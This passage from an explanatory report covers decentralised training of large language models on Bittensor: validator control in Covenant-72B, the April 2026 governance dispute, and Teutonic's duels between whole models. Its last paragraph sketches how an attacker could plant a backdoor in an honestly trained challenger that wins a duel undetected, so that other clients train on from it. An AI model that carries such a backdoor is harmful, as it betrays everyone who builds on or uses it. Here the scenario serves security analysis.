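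Clients have little choice but to follow the list, because a client that combined other updates would drift away from the validator's model and score lower. Unlike in a hospital federation, the updates and the text are both public, so anyone can repeat the tests. But Lidin and colleagues describe no procedure for overruling a validator that publishes a bad list.

*Checkpoint-One*, Templar Research's progress report on the 72-billion-parameter run, states that the validator with the largest stake, or the most trustworthy one, still maintained the saved models. When validators ran out of memory, clients fell out of sync. The team chose the architecture, training text and learning rates, and adjusted the training during the run. For example, it held the learning rate flat for 13,500 steps when fewer clients than expected took part, and later cut the size of the combined steps to 65% when progress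 stalled.

Both runs also depended on commercial cloud storage, which Cloudflare provided for Covenant-72B. Each client wrote its updates to its own storage area and posted the access key on the blockchain. This gave every update a reliable timestamp and avoided direct connections between clients, but the storage company could have interrupted training.

### The April 2026 dispute

On April 9, 2026, a month after reporting the Covenant-72B results, Covenant AI left Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, of controlling the three-person group that approves network upgrades. Dare also alleged that Steeves had punished Covenant AI by suspending token payments to its subnets, removing its power to moderate its own channels,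 shutting down its subnet infrastructure and timing large token sales to put pressure on it. Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours. Dare and Steeves had co-written the Gauntlet paper.

Steeves replied the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) lists his answers. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote. He said he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's subnets because the subnets were not running, and that the sales affected their payments as anyone's would. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He had briefly stopped Dare from deleting critical posts, and he said he didn't know what the charge about infrastructure meant. He did not answer the charge that he controlled the upgrade group.

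According to Bittensor's *Governance* documentation, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation control protocol changes and other privileged operations, and the network has no on-chain voting. Steeves gave the foundation as his affiliation on the Gauntlet paper. The documentation supports Dare's claim that control of the network is centralised, but neither source shows that Steeves directs all three keys or that he punished Covenant AI. The specific allegations concern control of the software, and therefore of the rules that validators work under, rather than the scoring of updates.

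The formal arrangement had changed little by August 2026. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated that month, describes a system in which other groups would review the three key-holders' proposals, but the live network was not yet using this system. The review would provide no check until those groups had members.

Subnet ownership has changed more. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that investors can lock up a subnet's tokens over time, and the one with the greatest commitment can become its owner. Previously, an owner could stop managing a subnet and still collect 18% of its payments. But *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, in the community publication TAO Daily, noted in May that takeovers would begin only after a further transaction using the network's privileged powers.

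### Duels between whole models

Dare said that Covenant AI would continue decentralised training elsewhere. Steeves rebuilt Subnet 3 within days under the name Teutonic. In TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, he says that he wrote the original version of the old mechanism and that it was limited because it forced everyone to use the same hardware. Teutonic replaces the whole model instead of combining updates. Each client can train the current best model, the "king", in any way and submit the complete result as a challenger, which becomes the new king if it wins.

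dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the description published with the first large model, sets out the test. The evaluator runs both models on the same passages of 2,048 tokens. It derives the choice of passages from the blockchain record of the submission, so a challenger can't know them in advance. For each passage, it subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's. It then resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate a lower bound on the average improvement. The challenger wins only if that bound, at a significance level of 0.001, exceeds 0.0015.

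Over 70 days from June 2 to August 10, 2026, the subnet completed 2,163 duels, which produced 203 new kings. Even if every challenger's true improvement had been exactly at the threshold, only about two would have won by luck. The subnet's best model has 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62.3% over 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times its size. Clients chose their own training text, and the developers don't say whether anyone checked it for benchmark questions.

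Duels fix one of Gauntlet's weaknesses, because no change enters the model without a test, but they worsen another by giving a malicious client more influence. Such a client in Covenant-72B could contribute about one update in 17, whereas the winner of a duel supplies the whole model. An attacker could train a challenger honestly until it was good enough to win, and also plant a backdoor in it. The duel would probably miss the backdoor, and the other clients would then start training from the attacker's model.
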